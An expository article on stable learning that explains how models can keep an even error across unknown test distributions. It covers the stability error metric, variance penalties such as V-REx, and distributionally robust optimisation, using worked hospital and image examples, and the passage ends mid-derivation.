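# Stable learning: seeking even accuracy across unknown test distributions

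## Training once for test distributions nobody has specified

Stable learning is a formulation of the prediction problem in machine learning and a family of methods for solving it. A developer trains a model once, on one data set, and the model is then tested on several others whose distributions nobody specified beforehand. The aim is a low average error across those tests, with little variation from one test to the next. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) set out the problem in this form in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*. One of them, Peng Cui of Tsinghua University, has led much of the work since.

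### Ordinary training and the assumption behind it

In supervised learning each training example has *features* X, the things known about a case (a patient's age and income, or the pixels of a photograph), and an *outcome* Y, the thing to predict (whether the patient survives, which animal the photograph shows). A model f turns features into a prediction, and a *loss function* ℓ measures how far the prediction lies from the true outcome. Ordinary training, which the literature calls *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

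minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People who use a model care about its loss on new cases, though, and for those ERM relies on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. If that holds, and there are enough data for the class of models being used, a low training loss is good evidence of a low test loss. Without that assumption, this argument no longer applies. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that minimising average training loss favours every correlation that helps on the training data, including those that do not hold elsewhere. It cites studies in which models trained this way did worse than random guessing under severe distribution shifts.

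*Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial by Cui and Zhang at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, gives a medical illustration without numbers. A model learns to predict cancer survival from the records of one hospital, where patients with higher incomes survive more often, so ERM puts weight on income. At a second hospital, survival is much less related to income, so the model's predictions will tend to be too low for poorer patients and too high for richer ones. The usual safeguard, testing the model on held-out patients from the first hospital, would not have revealed this error because those patients show the same income pattern as the training data.

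### Where unreliable correlations come from

Cui and Zhang's diagnosis is that correlation itself is not at fault, only the indiscriminate use of it. They separate three sources:

- **Causation.** Summer raises ice cream sales.
- **Confounding.** A third variable drives both of the others. Income affects whether a bank offers a customer a financial product, and also whether the customer accepts. An analyst who ignores income will misjudge what the offer does.
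- **Sample selection.** The way people collect the data creates the link. If most of the dog photographs in a collection happen to show grass, grass predicts "dog" in that collection.

They call correlations that come from causation *stable*, and those that come from confounding or selection *spurious*. They use an interventionist definition of causation, in which T causes Y if changing T changes Y while everything else stays constant. For example, the lawn in a photograph of a dog doesn't cause the label "dog", because the label would still be correct if the lawn were removed.

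Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) show in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* how a spurious correlation can mislead an image classifier. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures in which most of the dogs were in water. Maps of the regions that mattered most for its predictions highlighted the water as well as the dogs. Such a model is prone to miss dogs on dry land and mistake cats near water for dogs.

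The hospital case fits this scheme less well. Income may well help patients survive where they pay for their own treatment, but it may hardly matter where somebody else pays. Income would then be a cause of survival by the tutorial's own test, yet its correlation with survival would still differ between the hospitals. So a causal relationship is not necessarily stable, and a method that relies on causality to achieve stability must also assume that the causal effect is the same everywhere.

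### Environments, covariate shift and concept shift

Kuang and colleagues define an *environment* as a joint distribution of features X and outcome Y. Each hospital is an environment, and its records are a data set drawn from it. Two environments can differ in the distribution of X, in the distribution of Y given X, or in both. A change in the distribution of X alone is called *covariate shift*. The mix of cases changes, but a case with given features has the same chance of each outcome as before. A change in the distribution of Y given X is called *concept shift*.

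Covariate shift can look like a change in the distribution of Y given X when one looks at a single feature. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, with water in 90% of the dog pictures and 10% of the cat pictures. A picture with water then shows a dog with probability 0.9. If the proportions are reversed in the test set, that probability falls to 0.1. But anyone who sees the whole picture gives the same answer in both sets. The distribution of Y given all of X has not changed, so this is covariate shift. Most of stable learning deals with this kind of case. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, define their task as prediction under a covariate shift of unknown form.

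Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned the distribution of Y given X exactly. But real models are approximations, and ERM makes the approximation good where training examples are plentiful, using whatever variables serve as proxies for the part of the relation that the model cannot express. Yu and colleagues had to build a mismatch between the model and the true relation into their simulations, because ordinary regression would otherwise have found the right features.

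The kind of shift also depends on which features were recorded. If the records include who paid for the treatment, the two hospitals may share one distribution of survival given the features and differ only in their mix of patients. Without that column, the same difference between the hospitals becomes a concept shift.

### Weighting the data towards a known test distribution

Covariate shift has a classical remedy, *importance weighting*, which Kuang and colleagues trace to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Each training example gets a weight equal to the ratio of the test density to the training density at its features:

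w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Minimising the weighted training loss then amounts, on average, to minimising the test loss:

E_test[ℓ] = Σₓ p_test(x) E[ℓ | x] = Σₓ p_train(x) w(x) E[ℓ | x] = E_train[w(X) ℓ]

The derivation assumes covariate shift because it requires E[ℓ | x] to be the same in both distributions. It also assumes that every kind of case in the test distribution can occur in training, since otherwise the ratio's denominator could be zero.

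Suppose 80 of 100 patients in the training hospital have high incomes and 20 have low ones, while the test hospital has equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a high-income patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a low-income one. With these weights, each group counts as 50 patients.

Statisticians have devised many ways to estimate the ratio, but most of them, as Kuang and colleagues note, require prior knowledge of the test distribution, which supplies the numerator. The weights also work only for the test distribution they were computed for. A third hospital where 90% of patients have low incomes would need weights of 0.125 and 4.5, and the model would have to be retrained. That is manageable if the hospital is known and can wait, but Kuang and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as online prediction, where the environment changes faster than anyone can retrain the model.

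### One model, many tests

Cui and Zhang's diagram compares ordinary, transfer and stable learning. It shows one model trained on Distribution 1 and tested on distributions 1 to n, with an accuracy for each test. Ordinary learning is evaluated by the accuracy on Distribution 1, the training distribution. Transfer learning is evaluated by the accuracy on Distribution 2, which the developer knows about. Stable learning is evaluated by the variance of the accuracies across all n distributions. Taken literally, this criterion would give a perfect score to a model that is equally bad on every distribution, so the 2018 problem statement also includes a small average error as a goal.

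Elsewhere in the tutorial, Cui and Zhang describe the task with unknown test data as "more practical & realistic" than the one with known test data, but it is also much harder to say anything definite about. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) state in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* that the problem is impossible without any prior knowledge or structural assumptions, because nothing then connects the unseen environments to the seen ones. Every approach therefore relies on some assumption or extra information. In distributionally robust optimisation, for instance, the developer chooses a set of distributions and trains the model against the worst of them.

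Four related research problems differ mainly in what the developer has available during training. In the table below, an *environment label* is a tag on each example that identifies the environment it came from.

| Problem | Training data | Knowledge of the test distribution | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Examples with outcomes from one or more source environments | A sample from it, often features without outcomes | Low error in that one environment |
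| Domain generalisation | Examples from several environments, usually with environment labels | None | Low error in environments absent from training |
| Invariant learning | Examples from several environments, usually with environment labels | None | A representation of X that has the same relation to Y in every environment |
| Stable learning | One pooled data set without environment labels | None | Low average error that varies little between environments |

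Invariant learning overlaps heavily with domain generalisation and differs mainly in its method. The best-known version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ(X) such that the expected outcome given Φ(X) is the same in every training environment. If water predicts "dog" strongly in one environment and weakly in another, the representation should exclude water. Kuang and colleagues object that this approach depends on having diverse training environments, because it can keep a correlation that happens to be constant across all of them but proves unreliable later. They add that the computation many such methods require grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

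The boundary between stable learning and domain generalization is partly a matter of convention. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, define their field by its use of source data only, which would make stable learning a special case of it. Liu, Shen and colleagues, who belong to Cui's group, treat stable learning as separate and classify it among methods that need no environment labels.

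The richer information has not reliably produced better models either. Liu and Cui (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, report that on DomainBed, a benchmark of image data sets, neither IRM nor a robust method that uses group labels improved on ERM. On tabular data, robust optimisation did not beat ordinary baselines such as logistic regression and tree ensembles. They attribute these results to the methods' unchecked assumptions about the data. The same caution applies to stable learning, because showing that ERM can fail does not show that a given alternative will do better.

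### Heterogeneous data without manual partitioning

Papers on stable learning often describe their setting as heterogeneous data without manual partitioning. *Heterogeneous* means that the training data come from more than one environment, such as different hospitals, time periods or sources of photographs. *Without manual partitioning* means that nobody has sorted the examples by environment, so the developer has no column that records which environment each example came from.

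Liu, Hu and colleagues observe that data of this kind are common because people assemble large data sets by merging sources and do not record where each example came from. Sorting the examples afterwards is laborious, and it may be unclear what to sort them by. Some methods try to recover the hidden groups from the data. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier versions of these methods for tacitly assuming that the groups are about equal in size, and their own setting allows one source to dominate.

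Kuang and colleagues describe training on a single environment, while Yu and colleagues describe training data with "latent heterogeneity". The two descriptions are formally compatible because a mixture of several joint distributions is itself a joint distribution. A pooled data set without environment labels therefore counts as a sample from one environment.

This concern arose with small models, but it also applies to foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad collections of data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that developers pool data across domains, languages and users and often optimise average performance, so a model can perform well overall but poorly for rare users or less represented languages.

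### The name, and a different "stability"

The term "stability" came from statistics. In *Stability* (2013), the statistician Bin Yu argued that a scientific conclusion should survive reasonable perturbations of the data, and stressed that stability is always relative to a particular aim and perturbation. In her brain-imaging example, whether to scan a volunteer for two hours or an hour and fifty minutes is a judgement call, so the features that seem to drive a patch of visual cortex should not depend on it. She chose models partly for the stability of their estimates, which cut the number of predictors by 60% and reduced predictive performance by 1.3%.

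Kuang and colleagues cite Yu for the term "stability" but give it a narrower meaning, using it to mean the standard deviation of a model's error across environments. Yu mostly considers perturbations that drop or resample some of the data and leave the underlying population unchanged, whereas Kuang and colleagues change the population. Cui and Zhang also cite Yu, and say that stability concerns the "true model" while robustness concerns predictive performance. They leave open how far to press this distinction, calling stable learning an "(intrinsic?)" route to robust prediction. By 2022, when Cui and Athey wrote a Perspective article on the subject, "stable learning" referred to a wider programme of using ideas from causal inference to make predictive models more stable, fairer and easier to explain.

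Learning theory has an older notion, *algorithmic stability*, that is easy to mistake for this one. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, describe it as insensitivity of an algorithm's output to small perturbations of the training data. For an algorithm A with a numerical output and a training set z of n examples, one common measure is

(1/n) Σᵢ (A(z) − A(z₋ᵢ))²

where z₋ᵢ is the training set without example i. It is the average squared change in the output when one example, picked at random, drops out. Theorists value the property because suitable versions of it guarantee generalisation, but generalisation there means performance on fresh draws from the training distribution. Take the first hospital again, with a million patients on file. Removing any one of them barely alters the weight that a simple regression gives to income, so the algorithm is very stable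 in this sense, and its predictions at the second hospital are as wrong as before.

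## Variance of error across test distributions as a goal

### Average error and stability error

Kuang and colleagues measure even accuracy with two numbers. Let E be the set of test environments, |E| their number, and Error(Dᵉ) a model's error on the data set Dᵉ from environment e. The *average error* is the mean of these errors, and the *stability error* is their standard deviation:

Average error = (1/|E|) Σₑ Error(Dᵉ)

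Stability error = √[ Σₑ (Error(Dᵉ) − Average error)² / (|E| − 1) ]

Each environment counts equally, regardless of the size of its data set. Any measure of error can be used. The 2018 paper uses root-mean-square error, while most of the examples below use the share of wrong predictions. The stated goal is a small average error and a small stability error, with no fixed weighting between them.

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) sets the stricter target of a model with "uniformly small error on any data point". This definition does not depend on environments. If a model's expected error is at most c for every possible x, and only the distribution of X changes, then its error in any environment is a weighted average of numbers no larger than c. Its error in every environment therefore lies between 0 and c, which limits both the average error and the spread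 across environments.

The converse does not hold, because a model can have zero stability error and still be much less accurate on some patients than on others. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of routine patients and 40% of complicated ones. Its error is 0.05 at a hospital with only routine patients, 0.40 at one with only complicated patients, and 0.10 at one where one patient in seven is complicated. If every test hospital has that last mix, the stability error is zero, although the model is still wrong about 40% of complicated patients at each hospital. This model would not meet Shen and colleagues' target.

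Their target cannot literally be met where outcomes are partly random. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus a small bounded deviation and noise, and they try to estimate the linear part accurately so that the predictable part of the error stays small for every x. In their simulations, they still report average error and stability across test environments.

### Three models on four test sets

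The table compares three models at four hospitals. The first two hospitals have only routine patients, the third has the one-in-seven mix, and the fourth has only complicated patients. Model A is the one just described, and Model C's predictions are guesses. Model B is a little worse than A at the first three hospitals and much better at the fourth.

| Model | Errors on the four test sets | Average error | Stability error | Average + 5 × stability |
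|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.175 | 0.013 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |

Stability error alone favours C, and average error alone favours A, in spite of its 40% error at the fourth hospital. (Worst-case error gives the order B, A, C.)

The last column gives the score that Kuang and colleagues use to tune their algorithm and its competitors. They choose settings, such as the strength of the penalties on a model's coefficients, to minimise average error + λ × stability error on validation data, with λ = 5. B has the best score by a wide margin, but guessing (C) beats A, even though A has a lower error on all four test sets. Making A worse can even improve its score. If its errors at the first two hospitals rise from 0.05 to 0.10, its average error rises to 0.175 but its stability error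 falls to 0.150, which improves its score from 0.99 to 0.925.

The rule only picks among candidate settings, so it does harm only if something like C is among them. This can happen because a heavy enough penalty on the coefficients shrinks a model to a constant prediction.

### What should set the multiplier

For these models, B beats A when λ exceeds about 0.16. Guessing beats A when λ exceeds about 2.1, and beats B when λ exceeds about 25. The 2018 paper gives no argument for the value 5.

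One minimal requirement is that lowering an error should never worsen the score. With n test environments, errors eᵢ and stability error s, the score changes with eᵢ at the rate

1/n + λ (eᵢ − average error) / ((n − 1) s)

An error can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations below the average, so the rate is never negative if λ ≤ 1/√n. For four environments, this limit is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, B still ranks first with 0.18, compared with 0.23 for A and 0.50 for C.

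Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) study the same kind of score as a training objective in *Risk Variance Penalization*. They show that the mean plus λ standard deviations is a worst case, the largest weighted sum of the environments' errors over a certain set of weightings. When λ is large, that set includes weightings that give the easier environments negative weights, so a higher error in those environments lowers the total, as happened with A.

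They also propose a statistical way to choose λ. If the environments are random draws from a larger population, the average error over n of them has a standard error of about s/√n. The mean plus 1.96 s/√n is then a 97.5% upper confidence limit for the population's average error. This gives λ = 1.96/√n, or 1.13 for three environments and 0.98 for four. The method relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for so few environments. The limit also applies only to the average error. λ shrinks with more environments because the average becomes more certain, but the error at a new hospital may be just as high as before.

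Someone concerned about error at the next hospital needs a multiplier that does not shrink. If errors were normally distributed across environments, 5% of environments would exceed the mean by more than 1.64 standard deviations. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality says that at most 1/(1 + λ²) of environments lie λ or more standard deviations above the mean. For λ = 5 this is 1/26, or about 4%. Read this way, a multiplier of 5 gives a very cautious bound on the error in a bad environment. For A the bound is 0.99, which is nearly useless because no error rate can exceed 1 and guessing guarantees 0.50.

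Reporting the two numbers separately avoids the choice, but anyone who must pick a single model still makes it implicitly. Most benchmarks use neither the stability error nor a combined score. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that these benchmarks report average performance over the test environments, or emphasise the worst group if they deal with shifts between subpopulations.

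### Environments that differ in difficulty

Some environments are harder than others for every model. Suppose the best possible predictor would be wrong about 2% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another, because the second hospital records less about its patients. This predictor would have an average error of 0.11 and a stability error of 0.127. The only way to equalise its error rates is to make it wrong about an extra 18% of patients at the first hospital. With λ = 5, this change would improve the combined score, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.20.

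A natural remedy is to compare *regret*, a model's error minus the lowest error that any available model could reach in the same environment. In the hospital example the best model has zero regret at both places. As a rough stand-in for the best achievable error in the three-model table, take the best of the three on each test set. The regrets are then:

- A: 0, 0, 0 and 0.21
- B: 0.11, 0.12, 0.08 and 0
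- C: 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.31

Guessing no longer looks perfectly stable, because it gives up more accuracy where the task is easy. With λ = 5, the scores become 0.58 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.73 for C, so A again scores better than guessing.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) makes the corresponding point about worst cases, using an example with two candidate models and two distributions, one noise-free and one quite noisy. Choosing the model with the smaller worst-case error leaves a regret of up to 0.21, because the noisy distribution determines which model is chosen. Choosing by worst-case regret leaves at most 0.03. However, the model chosen by regret is not necessarily better on each distribution.

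The drawback of regret is that computing it requires an estimate of the best achievable error. On a benchmark, researchers can get one by training a separate model on part of each test environment, but they have no data to train on for an environment that nobody has seen yet. Without that estimate, they can't tell how much of a difference in raw error arises because one environment is harder and how much because the model handles it worse. Still, since B's error on the fourth test set is 0.19, at least 0.21 of A's 0.40 there is avoidable.

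### Which environments, and how many cases

The stability error depends on the choice of test environments as much as on the model. For model A, it equals the gap between its two error rates, 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, times the standard deviation of the share of complicated patients across hospitals. A benchmark of similar hospitals would therefore make A look stable. Leaving out the fourth test set reverses the ranking, with A scoring 0.21 and B scoring 0.22 at λ = 5. Anyone who reports a stability error should say how the test environments were chosen and how far they differ from the training data.

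Small test sets distort the measurement in the opposite direction, because chance makes measured errors differ even when the true errors are equal. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), which studies differences in model performance between groups of people, proves that the measured variance overstates the true variance on average. It warns that developers trying to remove disparities that are partly noise may therefore sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

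For error rates the size of the distortion follows from the binomial distribution. With nₑ independent cases in environment e and a true error rate pₑ, the measured rate p̂ₑ has a sampling variance of pₑ(1 − pₑ)/nₑ. On average, the measured variance between K environments exceeds the true variance by the mean of these terms. The corrected estimate subtracts an estimate of that mean:

corrected variance = max(0, measured variance − (1/K) Σₑ p̂ₑ(1 − p̂ₑ)/(nₑ − 1))

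*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the general form of this correction and traces it to a 1954 paper by Cochran. The subtraction alone gives an unbiased estimate if the estimates of the sampling variances are unbiased. Setting negative results to zero, as is conventional, reintroduces a small upward bias.

Suppose each of the four test sets has 100 cases. The correction barely changes model A's stability error, which falls from 0.168 to 0.165. Model B's measured variance is 0.00017, while sampling alone would produce about 0.0015, so its corrected stability error is zero. A perfectly stable model with B's average error would typically show a spread of nearly 0.04 on such test sets. Multiplied by 5, that spread adds more to the score than the average error does. Sampling noise therefore matters most when comparing models that are all fairly stable,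 as papers on stable learning often need to do.

Adding cases to each test set solves this problem but does not make up for having few environments. If errors were normally distributed across environments, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on four environments, would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value, or from 0.10 to 0.63 for model A.

Randomness in training also causes error to vary. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image network 60,000 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, but after a correction similar to the one above, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. The estimate was larger when the test distribution differed from the training distribution.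 For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. These amounts are small compared with the differences between A's test sets, but fine-tuning results can vary much more between runs. For the language model BERT-large on one small task, the estimate was 2.08 points. Averaging each environment's error over several training runs helps avoid mistaking the effect of a lucky seed for stability.

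### Training on the variance of risks

If the training data carry environment labels, a developer can put the variance into the training objective itself. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call their version V-REx. Write Rₑ(θ) for the *risk* in environment e, meaning the expected loss there of a model with parameters θ. With m training environments, V-REx minimises

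R₁(θ) + … + Rₘ(θ) + β Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ))

With β = 0 and environments of equal size, this objective is ERM. As β grows, it puts more weight on making the risks equal. The method assumes that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, though perhaps more strongly.

Its best-known test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. The makers of the data set flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that looks only at shape is right 75% of the time at best. A model that looks only at colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Colour gives error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 in training, and shape gives 0.25 in both. ERM prefers colour. Measured in error rates, the V-REx objective favours shape once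 β exceeds 80, because the variance for colour is only 0.0025 and the difference in summed error is 0.20. (The actual experiments used a smooth loss, for which the threshold differs.)

ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, while V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 66.9% on the test, and a model that saw the digits without colour scored 73.0%. V-REx also did better than IRM on variants that added covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks force the coefficients of a linear model to be the causal ones. The proof assumes that the causes of Y are among the features and that the training environments include three different interventions on every feature, which a developer will rarely have.

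The result did not carry over to standard benchmarks. The same paper reports tests of V-REx on four DomainBed data sets, with settings chosen using only validation data from the training environments. V-REx scored 52.1% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, and ERM scored 52.0%. On the other three data sets, which contain ordinary images, the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other, and ERM was ahead on one. The paper marks some of its earlier Colored MNIST figures as tuned on the test set, so part of the original advantage came from information a developer would not have.

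Xie and colleagues replace the variance by the standard deviation, which turns the objective into the 2018 tuning rule applied to labelled training environments:

mean of the risks + λ × standard deviation of the risks

Xie and colleagues tested this *risk variance penalisation* on PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on three styles and recorded the worst accuracy over all four. With λ = 1.13, the penalty improved on ERM by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the style left out. Each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the method's own results over ten repetitions, which they attributed to having only four environments. The gains are probably overstated, since they report the best accuracy each method reached at any point in training. With λ = 100, accuracy was lower than with ERM for all four styles. On VLCS,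 another image collection, they saw no consistent improvement.

### How variance penalties go wrong

Unequal noise does more damage in training than in evaluation, because it can lead a model to the wrong features. Krueger and colleagues work through a case in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. With all coefficients set to 1, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where N_Y and N₂ are independent noise. A model that predicts aX₁ + bX₂ has the mean squared error

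(a + b − 1)² σ₁² + (b − 1)² σ_Y² + b² σ₂²

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of X₁, N_Y and N₂. If only σ₂² differs between environments, equal risks require b = 0, and the best remaining choice is a = 1. The model then relies on the cause, as it should. If only σ_Y² differs, equal risks require b = 1, and the best choice is a = 0. The model now ignores the cause and relies entirely on the effect. Suppose σ_Y² is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and σ₂² is 5 in both. The causal model has errors of 1 and 4. The model with equal risks has an error of 5 in each, so it is worse everywhere.

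Their simulations confirm the problem. In one task with unequal noise in Y, the squared error of the weights on the effects of Y was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. They tried subtracting the variance of Y from the risk in each environment, as a crude form of regret. This did not help, and it made results worse in tasks where the noise in Y was equal. The variance of Y is a poor measure of difficulty because it includes the variation that the features explain.

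*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses how the penalty acts while a model is starting to use a feature. Let b be the model's reliance on that feature, Lₑ the risk in environment e when b = 0, and cₑ the rate at which using the feature lowers the risk there. For small b the risk is roughly Lₑ − cₑb, and its variance across environments is

Var(L) − 2b Cov(L, c) + b² Var(c)

If all environments start with the same risk, only the last term remains, and it discourages reliance on any feature whose usefulness varies. If the starting risks differ, the middle term dominates at first. The penalty can then increase the model's reliance on an unreliable feature because that feature helps most in the environments with the highest starting risk.

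Variance also falls when the better result gets worse. With two environments whose risks are R₁ and R₂, the gradient of the variance is proportional to (R₁ − R₂)(∇R₁ − ∇R₂), so training can reduce the variance by lowering the higher risk or raising the lower one. Krueger and colleagues accept this, since on Colored MNIST the training risk has to rise before the model stops relying on colour. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a defect. It aims to make a language model behave equally well across contexts, one of which is a reliable reference, and the plain penalty can equalise them by making behaviour in the reference context worse. The proposed method blocks the penalty's gradient through the reference context, so the penalty acts only through the other contexts.

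Equal risks are not enough to find the right feature either. Xie and colleagues trained models on Colored MNIST to have nearly equal risks at various levels, without trying to reduce the average. The models ignored shape and learned rules based on colour, sometimes in opposite directions. The average term is therefore essential in training, as it is in the three-model table.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Krueger and colleagues got their best results on Colored MNIST by raising β sharply after about 100 passes through the data. Before a network has learned anything useful, a strong penalty pushes it towards a constant prediction. Once it has memorised the training examples, all the risks are close to zero and so is their variance, even under plain ERM. They suggest raising the penalty when overfitting begins, but this idea came from watching runs on Colored MNIST, and they say it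 needs a test on another task. The penalty's strength is still hard to choose in newer uses. *RVPO* (2026) penalises variance across the objectives that a language model is trained to satisfy, and reports that performance on medical questions rose and fell irregularly as the coefficient increased. It used one training run per setting, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### One data set without environment labels

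Stable learning starts from a single data set without environment labels, so the variance penalty cannot distinguish between models. With only one environment, each model has a single risk, and the variance of that risk is zero. The formula for the stability error is also undefined, because it divides by |E| − 1 = 0.

Splitting the data at random does not help, because all the parts come from the same distribution. Suppose the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled and the environment labels discarded. In any random half, predicting from colour gives an error rate of about 0.15, and predicting from shape gives about 0.25. Both rates vary only by chance, so the variance no longer counts against colour, which has the lower average error. The environments in an artificial split have to differ systematically, and someone must decide how.

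Kuang and colleagues combine average error and stability error when they tune their algorithm, though not in the training objective. They build validation sets by resampling the training data in a biased way. Ideally, the joint distribution of the features would change from one validation set to the next while the relation between the stable features and the outcome stayed the same, but they don't know in advance which features are stable. So they first run their method, treat the features with little estimated effect on the outcome as unstable, and vary the distribution of those. They then choose the settings with the lowest combined score over the validation sets.

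Their simulations create environments by biased resampling. They keep an example with probability r if an unstable feature agrees with the outcome, and with probability 1 − r if it does not. Suppose the two agree in 900 of 1,000 training examples. With r = 0.1, about 90 examples of each kind remain, so the feature and the outcome are no longer correlated. To reverse the correlation, so that only 10% agree, r must be about 0.012. That leaves about 110 examples, nearly all from the 100 in which the feature and the outcome disagreed. Resampling could not have produced such examples if the training data had contained none.

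The procedure is also partly circular. If the method mistakes an unstable feature for a stable one, no validation set will deliberately vary that feature. A model that relies on it may then have a low stability error in validation and still fail at a new hospital.

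## Worst-case error and distributionally robust optimisation

A stability penalty can improve a model's score when the model gets worse. Judging models by their largest error avoids this, because raising the error in one environment never lowers the maximum. By this criterion, the three models tested at four hospitals rank B (0.19), A (0.40) and C, which guesses (0.50). The maximum ignores all smaller errors, so a model with errors of 0.19, 0, 0 and 0 ties with B, although its stability error is 0.095, about seven times B's. Its larger spread is hardly a fault, though, because it is at least as accurate as B at every hospital.

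*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) uses the worst case as a training objective. The developer chooses a set U of distributions, the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them:

minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

ERM is the special case in which U contains only the training distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In machine learning, Liu and colleagues state the problem of unknown test distributions in this form in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, with U containing every environment that could occur. Nobody can write that set down, so a developer has to pick a substitute, and the choice determines which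 shifts the model will withstand.

### Reweighting the examples

An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. If P is the training distribution, Q is another one and t = Q/P, then

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(t)]

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Choosing φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, in the convention of *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). (Some papers halve it.) The uncertainty set is a *ball*, which contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ.

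On a training set, t is a sample weight. In the hospital where 80 of 100 patients have high incomes, weights of 0.625 for high-income patients and 2.5 for low-income patients turned the records into an equal mix. The chi-square divergence of that mix is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² ≈ 0.56, while that of the mix with 90% low-income patients is 3.06. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains only the first of these mixes. Importance weighting required the developer to know the test mix, whereas DRO prepares the model for the worst distribution in the ball. That distribution need not differ from the training set in income, because the weights can depend on anything, including the model's error on each patient.

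Training alternates between finding the worst weights for the current model and taking a gradient step to lower the weighted loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) gives formulas for the worst weights. For a KL ball, each weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), and a binary search finds the τ at which the divergence equals ρ. For a chi-square ball, the weights rise linearly with the loss, as long as none would be negative. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead caps every weight at 1/α, so the objective is the average loss on the worst fraction α of the examples. These objectives are also practical for large networks. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) reports experiments on ImageNet and describes software that adds them to an existing training program with three extra lines of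 code.

Reweighting the training data cannot add a kind of patient that the data lack. This seriously limits KL and chi-square balls, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such balls leave out too many relevant distributions.

### Moving the examples

A *Wasserstein distance* measures the least average cost of moving probability to turn P into Q. The developer sets the cost c(z, z′) of moving an example from z to z′, such as the squared distance between them. A Wasserstein ball around the training data includes distributions that contain unrecorded patients, provided they resemble recorded ones closely enough. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), a well-calibrated Wasserstein ball can serve as a confidence set for the true distribution, but a KL ball typically cannot.

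Searching over all these distributions looks intractable, but a duality result reduces the search to one small problem per training example. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, state it as follows:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ c(z, zᵢ)] }

Here γ sets the weight of the penalty for moving an example. Each example moves to the point where its loss minus the weighted penalty is highest. Liu and colleagues fix γ instead of ρ, find each moved example by gradient ascent on its features, and train the model on the results, which is a form of adversarial training. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes that exact solutions exist only for certain combinations of loss and penalty.

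Linear regression has an exact solution that shows what the method does. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the cost is the squared distance between feature vectors, and the outcome cannot move. If the model has coefficients b and a root-mean-square error of R on the training data, solving the two inner problems gives

worst-case root-mean-square error = R + √ρ × √(Σⱼ bⱼ²)

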